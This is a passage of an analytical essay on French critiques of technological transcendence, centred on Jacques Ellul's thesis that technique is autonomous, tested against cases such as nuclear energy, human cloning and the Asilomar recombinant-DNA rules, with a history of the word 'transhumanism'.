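# French critiques of technological transcendence, from Jacques Ellul to the debate on converging technologies

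## The authors, the terms and the dispute

Since the 1950s, several French writers have argued that modern technology follows its own course, which neither governments nor moralists really control. Many of them also argue that the hope of using technology to escape ageing, death or the limits of the human mind is fundamentally religious or metaphysical, though its promoters present it as engineering. The jurist and sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the first argument its best-known form. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has made the second, chiefly against American plans to merge nanotechnology with biology, computing and cognitive science. Later French essayists have used both arguments against transhumanism and artificial intelligence.

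### Ellul, Charbonneau and Dupuy

Ellul (1912–1994) spent most of his life in and around Bordeaux. He took a doctorate in law at twenty-four and soon had a university post. Rognon (2017) recounts in *Le post-humain* that the Vichy government dismissed him in 1940 after a student denounced him. He learned to farm, joined the Resistance, forged papers and helped to save Jewish families. After the Liberation he served for six months as a deputy mayor of Bordeaux and concluded that politics was an illusion. From then until 1980 he taught the history of institutions. He knew Marx's work thoroughly but never became a Marxist. He was also a convert to Protestantism who wrote biblical commentary and ethics alongside his sociology. As a result, sociologists suspected him of theological premises, while theologians took him for a Marxist.

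Three of Ellul's 58 books matter most for the argument about technology: *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), *Le système technicien* (1977) and *Le bluff technologique* (1988). In *Société technicienne*, which compares Ellul with the theologian Paul Tillich, Vandenbroeck says Ellul wrote the 1954 book in 1948–50 and had trouble finding a publisher. French readers had little patience with it during the postwar boom. American readers took to it sooner, under the title *The Technological Society* (1964), and Rognon credits the novelist Aldous Huxley for Ellul's fame there.

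Ellul developed these ideas with Bernard Charbonneau (1910–1996), who became a teacher of history and geography. They met in 1929–30, when Ellul was a student, and Ellul later said that he would never have understood technical society without Charbonneau. In 1935 the two wrote a draft manifesto for the personalists, a movement that defended the free and responsible person against both the market and the mass state. Forty years later they organised resistance to a government scheme for developing the Aquitaine coast. Charbonneau is much less well known than Ellul, partly because publishers rejected his early books and he had to make copies for friends on a duplicator.

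Dupuy (born 1941) had a very different education. By his own account, on Stanford University's page *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, he studied at the École Polytechnique and the École des Mines, then entered the Corps des Mines, the elite body of state engineers. He describes himself there as a philosopher "with a background in mathematics and logic". In 1982 he founded a research centre at the Polytechnique for cognitive science and the philosophy of science.

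This report refers repeatedly to two of Dupuy's books. *Aux origines des sciences cognitives* (1994), published in English as *The Mechanization of the Mind*, is a history of cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication in machines and living things. According to the summary of the book in Stanford University's profile, the founders of cybernetics laid the foundations of both cognitive science and artificial intelligence. *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* followed in 2002. Matthew Childs, who reviewed the 2023 English translation, says that Dupuy wrote it in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks and aimed to improve humanity's chances of survival. The title names Dupuy's method, "enlightened doomsaying". He argues that people should treat a future catastrophe as fixed, so that they believe in it and therefore prevent it. The method requires an unusual model of time,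 which Dupuy calls projected time, a loop in which an announced future shapes the actions that bring it about.

### Technique is wider than technology

English readers of Ellul run into a translation problem at once. In everyday English "technology" means devices and the know-how behind them. In French, *technologie* in its strict sense means the study of techniques, much as biology means the study of living things, and Ellul kept to that sense: Rognon glosses it as discourse about technique. (Hence the title of the 1988 book. The bluff is in the talk about techniques, and the machines may work perfectly well.)

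Ellul uses the word *technique* very broadly. A note to the American edition defines it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, for a given stage of development. Machines are only one part of this. Rognon gives the examples of politics, art and leisure, all of which Ellul thought had become technical activities. An election campaign that tests its slogans, sorts its voters and spends its money where each vote costs least is technique in the full sense, even if nobody involved uses a computer, because it seeks the most efficient method.

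Most of the dispute concerns two of the characteristics that Ellul attributes to technique, autonomy and self-augmentation. By autonomy he means that technique develops by its own internal necessities and is not subject to outside economic, political or moral judgement. By self-augmentation he means that it grows because earlier techniques create problems that only further techniques can solve. Cars, for instance, bring congestion, which brings traffic engineering. Both theses concern technique as a whole, not a single machine that nobody can switch off, and this distinction becomes important once AI enters the argument.

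### Transcendence and its vocabulary

Technological transcendence is the use of technical means to surpass the human condition. Here, the human condition is chiefly what people receive without having made, such as birth, mortality and living nature, which critics call "the given". Both the word "transcendence" and the prefix in "transhumanism" have a religious past. Dante coined the verb *trasumanar* in the *Divine Comedy*, early in the fourteenth century. According to Dounot (2020), in *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme*, the verb describes God's grace lifting a soul above its natural state.

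Transhumanism today keeps the idea of an ascent but changes what brings it about. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) defines it as a philosophy and social movement which holds that science and technology can and should fundamentally improve the human condition. Its adherents disagree a good deal about the means, with some looking to genetics or drugs, others to implants, and others to machines that think. A 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation promoted the planned convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, known as NBIC.

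The singularity is a supposed moment after which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves beyond human understanding. Some people long for it and others fear it. English-language writers discuss this fear under the name AI risk, which covers the research and public debate on catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. The central case is runaway AI, a system that pursues unintended goals and that its makers can no longer correct.

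### Coutrot, Huxley and Teilhard

French critics of technological transcendence faced enthusiasts in France as well as in California, and a Frenchman was using the word "transhumanism" before Silicon Valley existed.

Jean Coutrot (1895–1941) was an engineer, a graduate of the École Polytechnique like Dupuy, and a pioneer of technocracy, the idea that experts should organise society on rational lines. In the late 1930s he ran a centre for the study of human problems, whose circle included Aldous Huxley and Alexis Carrel, a Nobel laureate in medicine who wanted to breed a biological elite. On 28 May 1939, at a meeting in Pontigny in Burgundy, Coutrot gave a talk that announced a "précis de transhumanisme". Dard and Moatti (2016) reconstruct the episode in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* and reproduce an Algiers newspaper of 17 May that already advertised the item, so the word was in use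 at least eleven days before the talk. Dunér dates the word to 1937, the year the centre filed its statutes, but 1939 is the safer date because all the dated uses in Dard and Moatti come from that year. Dounot has also found an isolated use of the word, without a definition, in a philosophical review of 1900.

Dard and Moatti find Coutrot wavering between three senses of the word in a single talk: a gathering of different psychological types around the truth, the sum of all the various humanisms, and the continuing transformation of man over time. Only the last resembles present usage. Dunér denies that Coutrot had any evolutionary development of human nature in mind, but this is hard to reconcile with a text quoted by Dounot, in which Coutrot hopes that man, having transformed his surroundings, will now act on himself and speed up his evolution towards "higher human types". Coutrot also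 expected that technique would then no longer outrun man or serve "absurd ends", but would serve the ascent of the species. He had thus noticed something like Ellul's problem fifteen years before Ellul's book came out, and he proposed to solve it by improving human beings.

The English biologist Julian Huxley, Aldous's elder brother and the first head of UNESCO, made the word "transhumanism" famous. Dunér has traced how he came to use it through his papers. In a private note of 11 February 1951, Julian picked up "transhuman" from T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and asked, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He used the word in public that April, in lectures in Washington. Many accounts wrongly say that he coined it in 1927, in *Religion Without Revelation*, probably because a revised edition of that book appeared in 1957, the year of his essay on the subject. Dard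 and Moatti had wondered whether Aldous, a friend of Coutrot's, carried the word from Coutrot to Julian or from Julian to Coutrot, and they doubted that anyone would ever know. Julian names Eliot in the note, which makes a debt to Coutrot less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism* (reprinted 2015) discusses education, better towns, population policy and teachable techniques of mystical experience, and hardly mentions machines. Its definition of transhumanism is mild: "man remaining man, but transcending himself, by realizing new possibilities". Behind this is a much bolder claim, that evolution has made humanity "managing director of the biggest business of all", the business of evolution itself, and that humanity cannot refuse the job. Huxley was also a committed eugenicist, which changes how the essay's call for "quality of people, not mere quantity" reads.

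Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, offered the most ambitious version of the hope. In his account, evolution leads towards consciousness. Rock and sea form the geosphere, living things form the biosphere, and human thought forms a third layer over the planet, which he called the noosphere. In time this layer draws together into a single supreme consciousness, the Omega Point, where evolution ends. The Catholic Church forbade him to publish these ideas, and *Le Phénomène humain* came out only in 1955, the year he died. Huxley wrote the introduction to the English translation. Dunér reports that the zoologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of the book as nonsense and blamed Huxley for its success.

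Teilhard also used the vocabulary early. Dard and Moatti quote his 1949 remark on each man's chance to "trans-humanise himself", and Dunér finds forms of the adjective in his writings from the late 1930s, beginning with *L'Énergie humaine*. Someone read aloud from that text at one of Coutrot's meetings in 1938, and Coutrot said he was struck by how closely it paralleled his own work. Teilhard is therefore a possible source for Coutrot's noun.

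Teilhard's Omega was bound up with Christ, whereas Huxley called God an erroneous hypothesis and in 1952 turned down an article of Teilhard's as not scientific enough. Yet the two men liked each other and thought they were saying much the same thing, and Dard and Moatti conclude that the border between Christian and godless transhumanism is hard to draw. This supports the French critics' claim that the secular project is a disguised religious one, but it falls well short of proof, because a friendship and a shared vocabulary in the 1950s do not establish what motivates researchers or investors seventy years later.

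It is also uncertain how much of today's movement comes from these men, though France's share in the hope of transcendence is easier to establish. Moatti has since written a history of French transhumanism from 1930 to 1980. In *A French History of Transhumanism*, Deprez (2021) fairly objects that Moatti's definition covers any discourse about another kind of human being, and so would include the Pythagoreans and Gnostics. Deprez dates the organised movement to the United States in the 1990s.

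The hope of transcending human limits through technology was enough to provoke the French critics. In 1963 Charbonneau published a book against Teilhard, whom its title calls the prophet of a totalitarian age. The American word "cyborg" was coined in 1960 for a human being with built-in machinery. When it reached France, Charbonneau and the Marxist philosopher Henri Lefebvre wrote scornfully of the "cybernanthrope". Ellul, who seems barely to have believed in cyborgs, spelled the word "kibert". He died before transhumanism became widely known, but Rognon, an admirer, thinks he foresaw it as an extreme form of the technical mentality.

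### The question in dispute

Huxley thought that humanity directs evolution and cannot give up that role, whereas Ellul thought that it no longer directs even its own methods. A recent case shows how hard it is to choose between these views on the evidence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Among other things, it asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Prominent people in the industry signed, but no pause followed. Vandenbroeck suggests that Ellul could have predicted this. Perhaps he could, but the outcome can also be explained more simply. Firms expected profits and governments feared rivals, so each had reasons to carry on. On that account, many people made choices, and the technology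 did not direct itself. A follower of Ellul will answer that this is how autonomy appears to the people involved, who all have their reasons and are in no position to stop. The reply has some force, but it makes the thesis difficult to refute, and critics of Ellul are entitled to ask what evidence would count against it.

The wish to surpass the human condition complicates matters further. If people now do things simply because they can, as Rognon puts Ellul's view, then this wish drives nothing and is at most a story people tell about a process already under way. If the wish does drive research, by shaping what looks worth funding and what counts as an obstacle, then a belief directs technology after all, and argument might change that belief. Dounot, an open enemy of transhumanism, quotes a 2013 American report on converging technologies. The report calls their progress inevitable but also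 proposes ways to overcome the barriers to it, which people who really thought it inevitable would hardly need to do.

Ellul's partial answer is that modern people have made technique sacred and serve it devoutly. If so, their faith only has to remove restraints on technology, not drive it. Whether he is right depends on two claims that the French writers often assert together but that need separate arguments. The first is that technology directs itself, and the second is that the wish to surpass the human condition is part of what drives it.

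## Technique and its autonomy in Jacques Ellul

The claim that technology directs itself depends heavily on Ellul's broad definition of technique. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) counts a method as technique only if someone worked it out deliberately, which rules out habit and personal knack, and if it works better than the known alternatives. A standard surgical procedure and a good police card index both qualify.

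Machines are the purest case of technique and, for Ellul, the earliest. But a factory's machines are useless until someone has arranged transport, credit, working hours and housing, and Ellul counted this arranging as technique too.

### Techniques before the eighteenth century

People have always had methods, so to argue that technique has become autonomous, Ellul has to show that something changed. He dates the change to the eighteenth century. Before then, he says, techniques covered only part of life. People owned few tools and made up for it with skill, so results varied from one craftsman to the next. Methods also did not spread easily, because each was tied to a particular culture and its climate, art and form of government. Ellul contrasts Roman law, which stopped at the Roman borders, with the Napoleonic code, which he says Turkey and Japan adopted.

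Efficiency was also only one motive among several. The great sword that Swiss soldiers carried in the sixteenth century came in at least nine forms, which Ellul attributes to the smiths' pleasure and the owners' vanity rather than to testing. Nineteenth-century manufacturers tried to bring beauty back by putting cast-iron flowers on sewing machines and engraving bulls' heads on tractors, but they soon gave this up as wasteful. Ellul thinks modern societies treat morality in much the same way, as an ornament to discard when it interferes with the mechanism.

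Ellul argues that people could once refuse techniques because these changed slowly and differed from place to place. His example is the Roman who withdrew to the country as a hermit and escaped military service and, largely, taxes. The argument relies heavily on this example, but the same empire ran on slaves, who had no such exit. Ellul also concedes in a 1964 foreword that taboos and rites determined the lives of earlier peoples too, though differently. The rest of his argument needs only a narrower contrast, which is plausible. Before the industrial age there was no common standard by which people everywhere ranked every method, so a village could keep doing things its own way without anyone showing it to be wrong.

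### Six characteristics of modern technique

Ellul briefly discusses two traits of modern technique that he considers obvious, rationality and artificiality, and concentrates on six others.

Ellul uses *automatism* to mean that the measured results of different methods determine which one people use. Picking the better method is then no more a decision than noticing that 4 is greater than 3. When surgeons learn how to perform a previously impossible operation, Ellul says, it is no longer "an object of choice", and they simply perform it. He also mentions a union leader who caused an outcry by saying that productivity was a social scourge during a recession. Ellul says people objected because the man had put his own judgement above the rule that whatever can be produced must be produced.

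*Self-augmentation* is growth that nobody plans. For example, a kitchen unit that grinds up household waste and washes it down the sink saves work, but the waste pollutes rivers. Bacteria need a great deal of oxygen to break it down, so engineers now have to find a way of putting oxygen into rivers. Ellul adds that having more techniques makes more combinations possible, so he expects growth to be geometric. He also argues that individual inventors matter less and less, and points to atomic physics, where researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point by 1939. This is good evidence that individual physicists were replaceable, but weaker evidence about whole societies, since all five countries were paying for physics.

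Ellul's third characteristic is the *unity* of technique (the translator's word is "monism"), meaning that nobody can keep its good parts without the bad. His extended example is the police. Everyone welcomes better methods of catching criminals, but to be sure of catching them the police need to know about everyone. In 1951 the prefect of police in Paris described files on anybody who had ever come under suspicion, whether or not they were charged. Ellul conservatively estimated that these files covered half the adult men in the country. On his account no malice was involved, and a well-meaning government that wanted efficient policing would end up with the same files.

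The *necessary linking* of techniques is closely related, and Ellul illustrates it with the history of the textile industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they ran short of yarn. Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than they could use, which led Cartwright to develop a power loom. Larger output required banks, railways and timetables. Workers gathered in cities, which became unbearable, and this created a demand for town planning and cinemas. Ellul traces the chain as far as propaganda, which he thinks became necessary when people had to consent willingly to the rest.

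*Universalism* is both geographical and qualitative. Geographically, the same methods spread to every country. France built an oil port at Lavéra, near Marseille, to international specifications for channel depth, docks and reservoirs, because tankers of more than 30,000 tons could not otherwise unload there. Without the port, each ton of crude cost about three dollars more. No foreign power forced the design on France. Qualitatively, methods spread into every activity, including rest, sex and music.

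The last characteristic is *autonomy*. Ellul begins with the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who treated the factory as a closed organism. It is not the engineer's job to ask what the factory makes or why. Ellul thinks technique as a whole now works like this, following its own rules and subject to no outside judgment. He makes exceptions for clock time, which constrains machines, and for physical and biological laws. Industrial bakers, for instance, could not adapt dough to their machines and succeeded only by changing the bread and then the public's taste for it.

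### Technique as a system

Ellul returned to the subject in 1977 with a book published in English as *The Technological System* (Ellul 1980). The translation uses "technology" for the French *technique*, but the concept is the same. The book adds the idea of a system. In 1954 Ellul had described a society full of techniques that supported one another. By 1977 he thought that they had joined together, so that each one had to fit the other techniques before it fitted any human need.

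For Ellul, computers made the difference because they carry information between sectors that used to work apart, such as transport, banking and administration, and let the whole adjust without a central office giving orders. He had already written in the first book that technique allows some variety, since the best method differs with climate, country and population, and he now added that computers allow more. A system with good information can tolerate regional government, odd clothes and rebellious opinions, as long as people do their jobs. He scorned an American author who was encouraged by engineers wearing bell-bottoms, since they did exactly the same engineering as before.

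However, the system lacks feedback in Ellul's strict sense, which requires a bad result to lead to a change at the source of the process. Softening the damage downstream is only compensation. French builders, for example, put up housing that was cheap by technical standards but disastrous for its residents. The authorities responded with social services, and the builders carried on with the same kind of housing for twenty years. Ellul also cites the supersonic airliner Concorde and a waste incinerator at Pau, both of which went ahead after people could see that they were mistakes. A computer can record the harm, but a human being has to carry the information back to the point of decision. Because that person comes from outside the system, Ellul thinks real feedback would breach its autonomy.

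Ellul's examples support his argument less than he wants. The United States was developing a supersonic airliner at the same time as Britain and France, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1971, after a campaign about cost and noise. Ellul also quotes the ecologist Edward Goldsmith, who said that anyone who fights malaria with DDT has to go on using it year after year. Yet the American government banned most uses of DDT in 1972. In both cases people outside the engineering responded to a bad result by acting on its source. Britain and France seem to have continued with Concorde because they had signed a treaty and did not want to lose face, which is a political explanation. Ellul could fairly reply that farmers replaced DDT with other insecticides, but this reply concerns insecticides in general and gives up the claim that nobody can turn back from a particular one.

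### The argument set out in steps

Ellul never wrote out the case for autonomy as a formal argument. Put together from both books, it goes roughly like this:

1. Wherever people can compare methods, the most efficient one displaces the others, and nobody really chooses it.
2. Each technique creates new problems, and only further techniques can solve them.
3. Techniques depend on one another so closely that nobody can accept some and refuse the rest, or keep the good uses and forbid the bad.
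4. Therefore neither politics nor morality steers the whole.

These three premises do not establish the conclusion, because all three could be true while governments still decided what technique was for. A builder may always use the best method, create new problems with it and depend on a dozen other trades, and still build the house that the client ordered. Ellul supplies the missing premise when he discusses the state, where he allows only two outcomes when a government intervenes. An intervention made for sentimental or theoretical reasons, he says, will achieve nothing or do damage, while an effective one relies on a political technique and so adds one technique to another.

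Ellul also conflates two kinds of autonomy. Practical autonomy means that the decisions of governments, firms and voters do not determine which techniques develop. Moral autonomy means that the people who develop and use techniques do not accept moral judgement as a reason to stop. Either can exist without the other. A country's people might condemn a weapon but be unable to do without it, or they might be able to stop a line of research but see no reason to.

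Ellul illustrates practical autonomy with the example of Peru's copper. In 1968 the Peruvian government asked the Soviet Union about exploiting the large deposits at Cuajone. Soviet experts studied the problem and advised Peru to give the work to the Americans, who alone had the necessary methods. Ellul concludes that technical superiority counts for more than ideology. This was true of the choice of contractor, but Peru still had to decide whether to mine the copper at all, and on what terms.

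Ellul's evidence for moral autonomy is mostly about attitudes. In 1961 the French education ministry surveyed students at the elite scientific schools and the classes that prepare for them. Almost all of them thought philosophy worthless, and they valued French lessons for help with writing reports. In 1963 a Soviet space official said that no force could stop space research. The students' low opinion of philosophy does not show that, as engineers, they would ignore a law or a public outcry. Ellul's more interesting point is that technical work teaches a morality of its own. It rewards people who are precise, hard-working and realistic, and they then judge other moral ideas by whether they are practical. If he is right, moral objections lose their force without being refuted.

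Ellul did not think that technique's autonomy was absolute in either sense. Some readers of the first book took him to mean that, and he replied in the second by comparing technique to a sovereign state, which is constrained by its neighbours and treaties but is still in a very different position from a colony. Similarly, a government can block a technique, or an economic crisis can deprive it of money, but Ellul denies that either can direct it. He adds that a government that goes against a technical imperative will eventually suffer for it.

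### Efficient at what?

The premise about efficiency is the easiest to attack. The comparison with 3 and 4 fails because methods, unlike numbers, have no single order. Efficiency is a ratio of results to resources used, so it has no meaning until someone specifies which results are wanted and which resources count. A bus is more efficient than a car for moving forty people along one road, but not for taking one person to a farm.

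Two examples that Ellul presents as technique correcting itself show the difficulty. He mentions firms that concentrated production in huge plants and then spread it out again, and others that accepted lower output per worker in return for steadier output. Each time, he says, people found that the old method was less efficient "from another point of view". But someone had to adopt that point of view, and nothing in the machinery required them to.

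Historians and sociologists of technology have since filled in the detail. In the 1980s Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the early bicycle. The high-wheeled model of the 1870s was fast and dangerous. Athletic young men liked it for both reasons, but many women and older riders wanted a bicycle that would not throw them over the handlebars. Air-filled tyres were introduced to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, thought them ridiculous until people began to win races on them. For some years there was no best bicycle, because riders had not agreed on what a bicycle was for. The safer design looks inevitable only in hindsight. Scholars have found similar choices in the design of many other machines, and Dupuy, for one, accepts that society takes part in technological development.

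Ellul has a reasonable reply for some situations. An army's enemy helps decide what counts as a good result, and so do a firm's competitors. Ellul says that only propaganda can answer propaganda. A general who prefers a beautiful sword loses to one who prefers a gun, and after enough battles only guns remain. Under strong competition the premise is close to true, but selection among rivals is enough to explain it, without any force inside technique. The automatism should then weaken wherever competition weakens, for instance inside a monopoly or under a treaty that both sides keep, and Ellul's account gives no reason to expect this.

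From this premise, Ellul also predicted that technical progress would crush capitalism. Capitalist firms, he noted, buy up patents and shelve them because they cannot afford to replace machines as fast as engineers improve them. They sometimes buy working machines and destroy them, as happened at England's largest glass factory in 1933. Ellul took these apparent counterexamples as proof of automatism, because he thought capitalism was standing in the way of technical progress and would be "crushed" for doing so. In 1977 he still thought that technology was pushing the world towards socialism. The prediction turned out badly, as the Soviet Union, which he had described as giving technical progress freer play, collapsed in 1991.

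### Problems that breed techniques

The premise about new problems has a good deal of everyday support, but it also has exceptions. Doctors eradicated smallpox by vaccination, and after the World Health Organization declared it gone in 1980, most countries stopped vaccinating against it because the problem was solved. Ellul would look for wider consequences. He argued that medicine, by lowering death rates, had brought on the danger of universal famine.

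In this case Ellul thought it possible to grow food for five billion people, but only "at the price of forced labor and a new kind of slavery". The world's population passed five billion in 1987 and eight billion in 2022. Farmers have fed most of these people with new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation, without worldwide forced labour. These methods led to fertiliser run-off and falling water tables, which agronomists are now working on. Ellul was therefore right that each remedy would lead to a further problem and then to a further remedy, but he was badly wrong about how much freedom would be lost. That loss was what had made the sequence alarming.

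The word "only" also causes difficulty in the claim that only further techniques can solve these problems. Suppose that a town gets rid of its traffic jams by closing the centre to cars. This looks like a political decision, but Ellul would call it town planning, and hence technique. His definition allows this, because a closure that works is a deliberate and effective method. But by that standard *every* remedy that works is a technique, whoever decided on it and for whatever reason. The premise is then true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about who is in charge. The extra premise about the state has the same flaw. If effective government counts as technique by definition, then the claim that politics cannot steer technique means only that ineffective politics cannot steer it.

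### The bomb and the reactor

Ellul's best-known example of unity is nuclear energy. He argues that research had to pass through the bomb because it was by far the simplest use of atomic energy, and that an industrial reactor required solving all the bomb's problems and some others. This is his reply to people of good will who wish scientists had developed atomic engines without the bomb. He cites a lecture that Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the wartime bomb laboratory, gave in Paris in 1958, and quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

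Ellul's claim that the atomic bomb had to come before nuclear power is false as a statement about engineering. Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago started a controlled chain reaction in a pile of graphite and natural uranium on 2 December 1942, more than two and a half years before the first bomb test in July 1945. Building the pile did not require solving the problem of setting off an explosion. For one of the two types of bomb, the reactor had to come first, because that bomb needed plutonium, which the Americans made in reactors. A power station needs things that Fermi's pile lacked, such as cooling and turbines, but none of them comes from bomb design.

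A better argument for Ellul's conclusion is that the military paid for the research. Fermi's reactor belonged to the bomb project, and without the war no government would have spent so much so quickly. Ellul himself calls the action of the state the deciding factor, and he adds that if the state had not been preparing for war, it would have funded none of the research, peaceful or military. On this argument, a political body could have stopped all of the research but could not have chosen only one half of it.

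The history of nuclear energy casts doubt on Ellul's view that the peaceful and military uses of a technique cannot be separated. In May 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues filed three patents, two for producing energy from uranium and one for an explosive charge. Both uses rested on the same knowledge, as Ellul would expect, but physicists could already distinguish them on paper, and governments later separated them in practice. Canada took part in the wartime project and went on to build power reactors, but never built a bomb. Germany and Japan have also run nuclear power stations without having nuclear weapons. A defender of Ellul can point out that these countries benefited from research that others had done for military reasons, and that a civil reactor leaves its owner closer to a bomb than before. Both points are true, and they support the claim that peaceful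 use makes military use easier, but they don't show that a country cannot have one without the other.

Ellul also calls it the "principal law of our age" that people use every technique as soon as it becomes available. The United States' use of two atomic bombs in August 1945 fits this law. The eighty-one years since do not, because several states have had far better bombs and none has exploded one in war. One could answer that deterrence is a kind of use, but if keeping a weapon in its silo counts as using it, it is hard to see what would count as leaving it unused.

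### Human cloning

Human cloning is a harder case. Ellul expected scientists to take over human reproduction. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964), the American edition of his first book, discusses forecasts for the year 2000 that the weekly *L'Express* had collected from Russian and American scientists. One forecast was that natural reproduction would be illegal and artificial insemination would supply a stable population of the highest human types.

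In 1996 researchers in Scotland produced a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of a cell from an adult ewe into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. In 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced two monkeys cloned by a version of the same method. Nobody has ever shown that a cloned child exists, though human beings would seem to be next. Dozens of countries forbid attempts to clone a human being. France made it a "crime against the human species" in 2004, and the UN General Assembly called for a ban in a non-binding declaration the following year.

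On one reading, the ban seems to refute Ellul's claim that technicians do not tolerate "being halted for a moral reason". Most people found the idea repugnant, legislators acted on that repugnance, and the ban has lasted almost three decades.

A follower of Ellul can reply that cloning is an inefficient technique, and that the legislators banned a practice nobody was going to adopt. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and cloned animals often die before birth or soon after it. Very few people want a cloned child, and those who cannot conceive have a far more efficient method in *in vitro* fertilisation, which has spread across the world. Laboratories still use cloning where it is useful, such as for copying prize livestock and making stem cells for research.

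It is difficult to decide between these readings while cloning remains dangerous, because moral objections and concerns about efficiency lead to the same conclusion. They would lead to different conclusions if cloning became safe and cheap. Surrogate motherhood is a better test for now, since the method works and many couples want it. French law has refused to recognise surrogacy contracts since 1994, on the ground that nobody may make the human body an object of trade. The refusal has lasted despite the hardship it causes those couples. Some of them go abroad and return with a child whose status the French courts then have to settle. The law has therefore changed what doctors do in France but has not stopped French people from using surrogacy elsewhere, so the case does not clearly support either Ellul or his opponents.

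### The Asilomar rules

In 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers worldwide to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that an altered bacterium might spread disease. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the work it funded in 1976. Over the next several years it gradually relaxed them, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

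Ellul noticed the episode at once but mentions it only in passing, listing Berg's group and Asilomar among the cases in which scientists saw the consequences of their work and demanded a halt. He doesn't ask how this fits with his later statement in the same chapter that a researcher "must absolutely not pose the problem of good and bad".

Admirers of Asilomar regard it as a model of restraint. Scientists stopped work voluntarily, before any accident, in a field where the first to publish could expect fame. They resumed under strict rules, which they loosened as experience showed that the danger was smaller than they had feared. In some places the public also had a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents investigated it, and the panel decided to let it go ahead under conditions. People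 who investigate a risk and find it small should relax the rules, so the fact that the research resumed does not prove that nobody could have stopped it.

Ellul's case is at least as strong here as it was for cloning. The organisers limited the agenda to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This turned a moral question into a technical one, which is what Ellul says technicians do. One of the main safeguards, a strain of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, was a new technique for dealing with a problem caused by an earlier one. By the time the rules faded there was a biotechnology industry, and the first human insulin from altered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

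Both accounts rest on the same facts but differ about what would have happened if the risk had turned out to be large. It did not, so we can't settle the question from the history. Compliance with the pause is still awkward for Ellul in one respect. For some months, many competitive people refrained from doing something they knew how to do because it might harm others. That is a moral reason, even if the remedy they settled on was technical.

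### What would count against the thesis?

A defender of Ellul can answer all three cases, which is itself a problem. If a government goes along with the engineers, the defender can say that technique has prevailed. If it resists and things go badly, resisting was foolish, and if it resists and things go well, it must have used a political technique. Ellul's examples of foolish resistance include the choice of oil over coal for heating, which he calls a political error but which looks very much like politicians steering technology.

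In *The Technological System*, Ellul cites with approval the sociologist John Boli-Bennet's definition of scientific knowledge, by which a statement is scientific only if some possible evidence could show it to be false. Ellul's general thesis that technique is autonomous does not clearly meet this standard. Several of his specific claims do meet it but turned out to be false, including those about capitalism, food and the order in which people had to invent the atomic bomb and the nuclear reactor.

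Ellul's general thesis could be tested if his followers agreed to be bound by the result. A society that refused an effective, cheap and widely wanted method on moral grounds, and did so for a long time without declining, would count against it. The Amish of North America are a candidate. Their communities decide case by case which machines to allow, asking what each would do to family and church. Ellul wrote that no social group can withstand the pressure of its surroundings without technique, yet the Amish population has grown rapidly for decades. Their example shows that refusal is possible at some scale, which Ellul's wording rules out, but not that a whole country could live as they do, since a state with a modern army protects them and they sell their produce to people who drive cars.

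A related complaint is that Ellul writes about technique as if it were an agent. In his sentences it "worships nothing, respects nothing", refuses judgement and pursues its own course, none of which a totality of methods can do. Ellul knew this. He wrote that the system has "no intention and no objective", and he denied that he was describing a fight between two gods called Morality and Technology. He explained that human beings make technique supreme by treating it as supreme. We can therefore restate his claims as claims about people. Engineers ignore moral objections, officials adopt whatever raises output, and the public approves. This version is more believable, but it also raises questions that his wording obscures about who these people are, what they stand to gain, and whether they might act differently.

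The Marxist economist Benjamin Coriat argued in 1976 that owners of capital decide which machines to use, and that they choose those that bring higher profits and keep workers under control. Ellul replied that the Soviet Union had no capitalists and used the same techniques with the same effects. This is a strong objection to a theory based on profit alone, but it gives less support to Ellul's own theory. The Soviet Union was in an arms race with the United States, and rivals that copy each other will come to look alike whatever their principles.

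### Determinism and the 1964 foreword

Critics have often called Ellul a determinist, and the last chapter of his American edition gives them good reason. He opens it by saying that it is "vanity to pretend" the coming technical world "can be checked or guided".

The foreword he added to the same edition in 1964 is quite different in tone. In it, Ellul says that he has described a social tendency, much as a physician predicts the course of a disease, and that events may prove him wrong. He says this could happen if a general war ended technological society, if God intervened, or if enough people became fully aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and asserted their freedom by upsetting the course of events. His forecast holds only if people do nothing, and he wrote the book hoping they would act. He defines freedom as the act of overcoming a necessity, which begins with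 recognising that the necessity exists.

This answers the charge of fatalism, since a doctor who says that a patient will die without treatment is not a fatalist. The last chapter is also a little less contradictory than it looks. Ellul's accusation of vanity there is aimed mainly at Communists, humanists and planners who expect to master technique through historical progress, a nobler spirit or a better plan. He hoped instead that individuals would refuse, each in his own work and family.

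But in the foreword, Ellul does not explain how individual acts could together become decisive. He says that a collective reality exists independently of individuals, and that an individual's acts at present have no influence on social, political or economic mechanisms. Yet he also says that these mechanisms may break if the number of determined individuals grows. In ordinary politics, individual acts add up through unions, parties, laws and courts, but Ellul dismisses these as techniques or illusions, so his theory allows for change while leaving few ways to achieve it.

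### Winner's restatement

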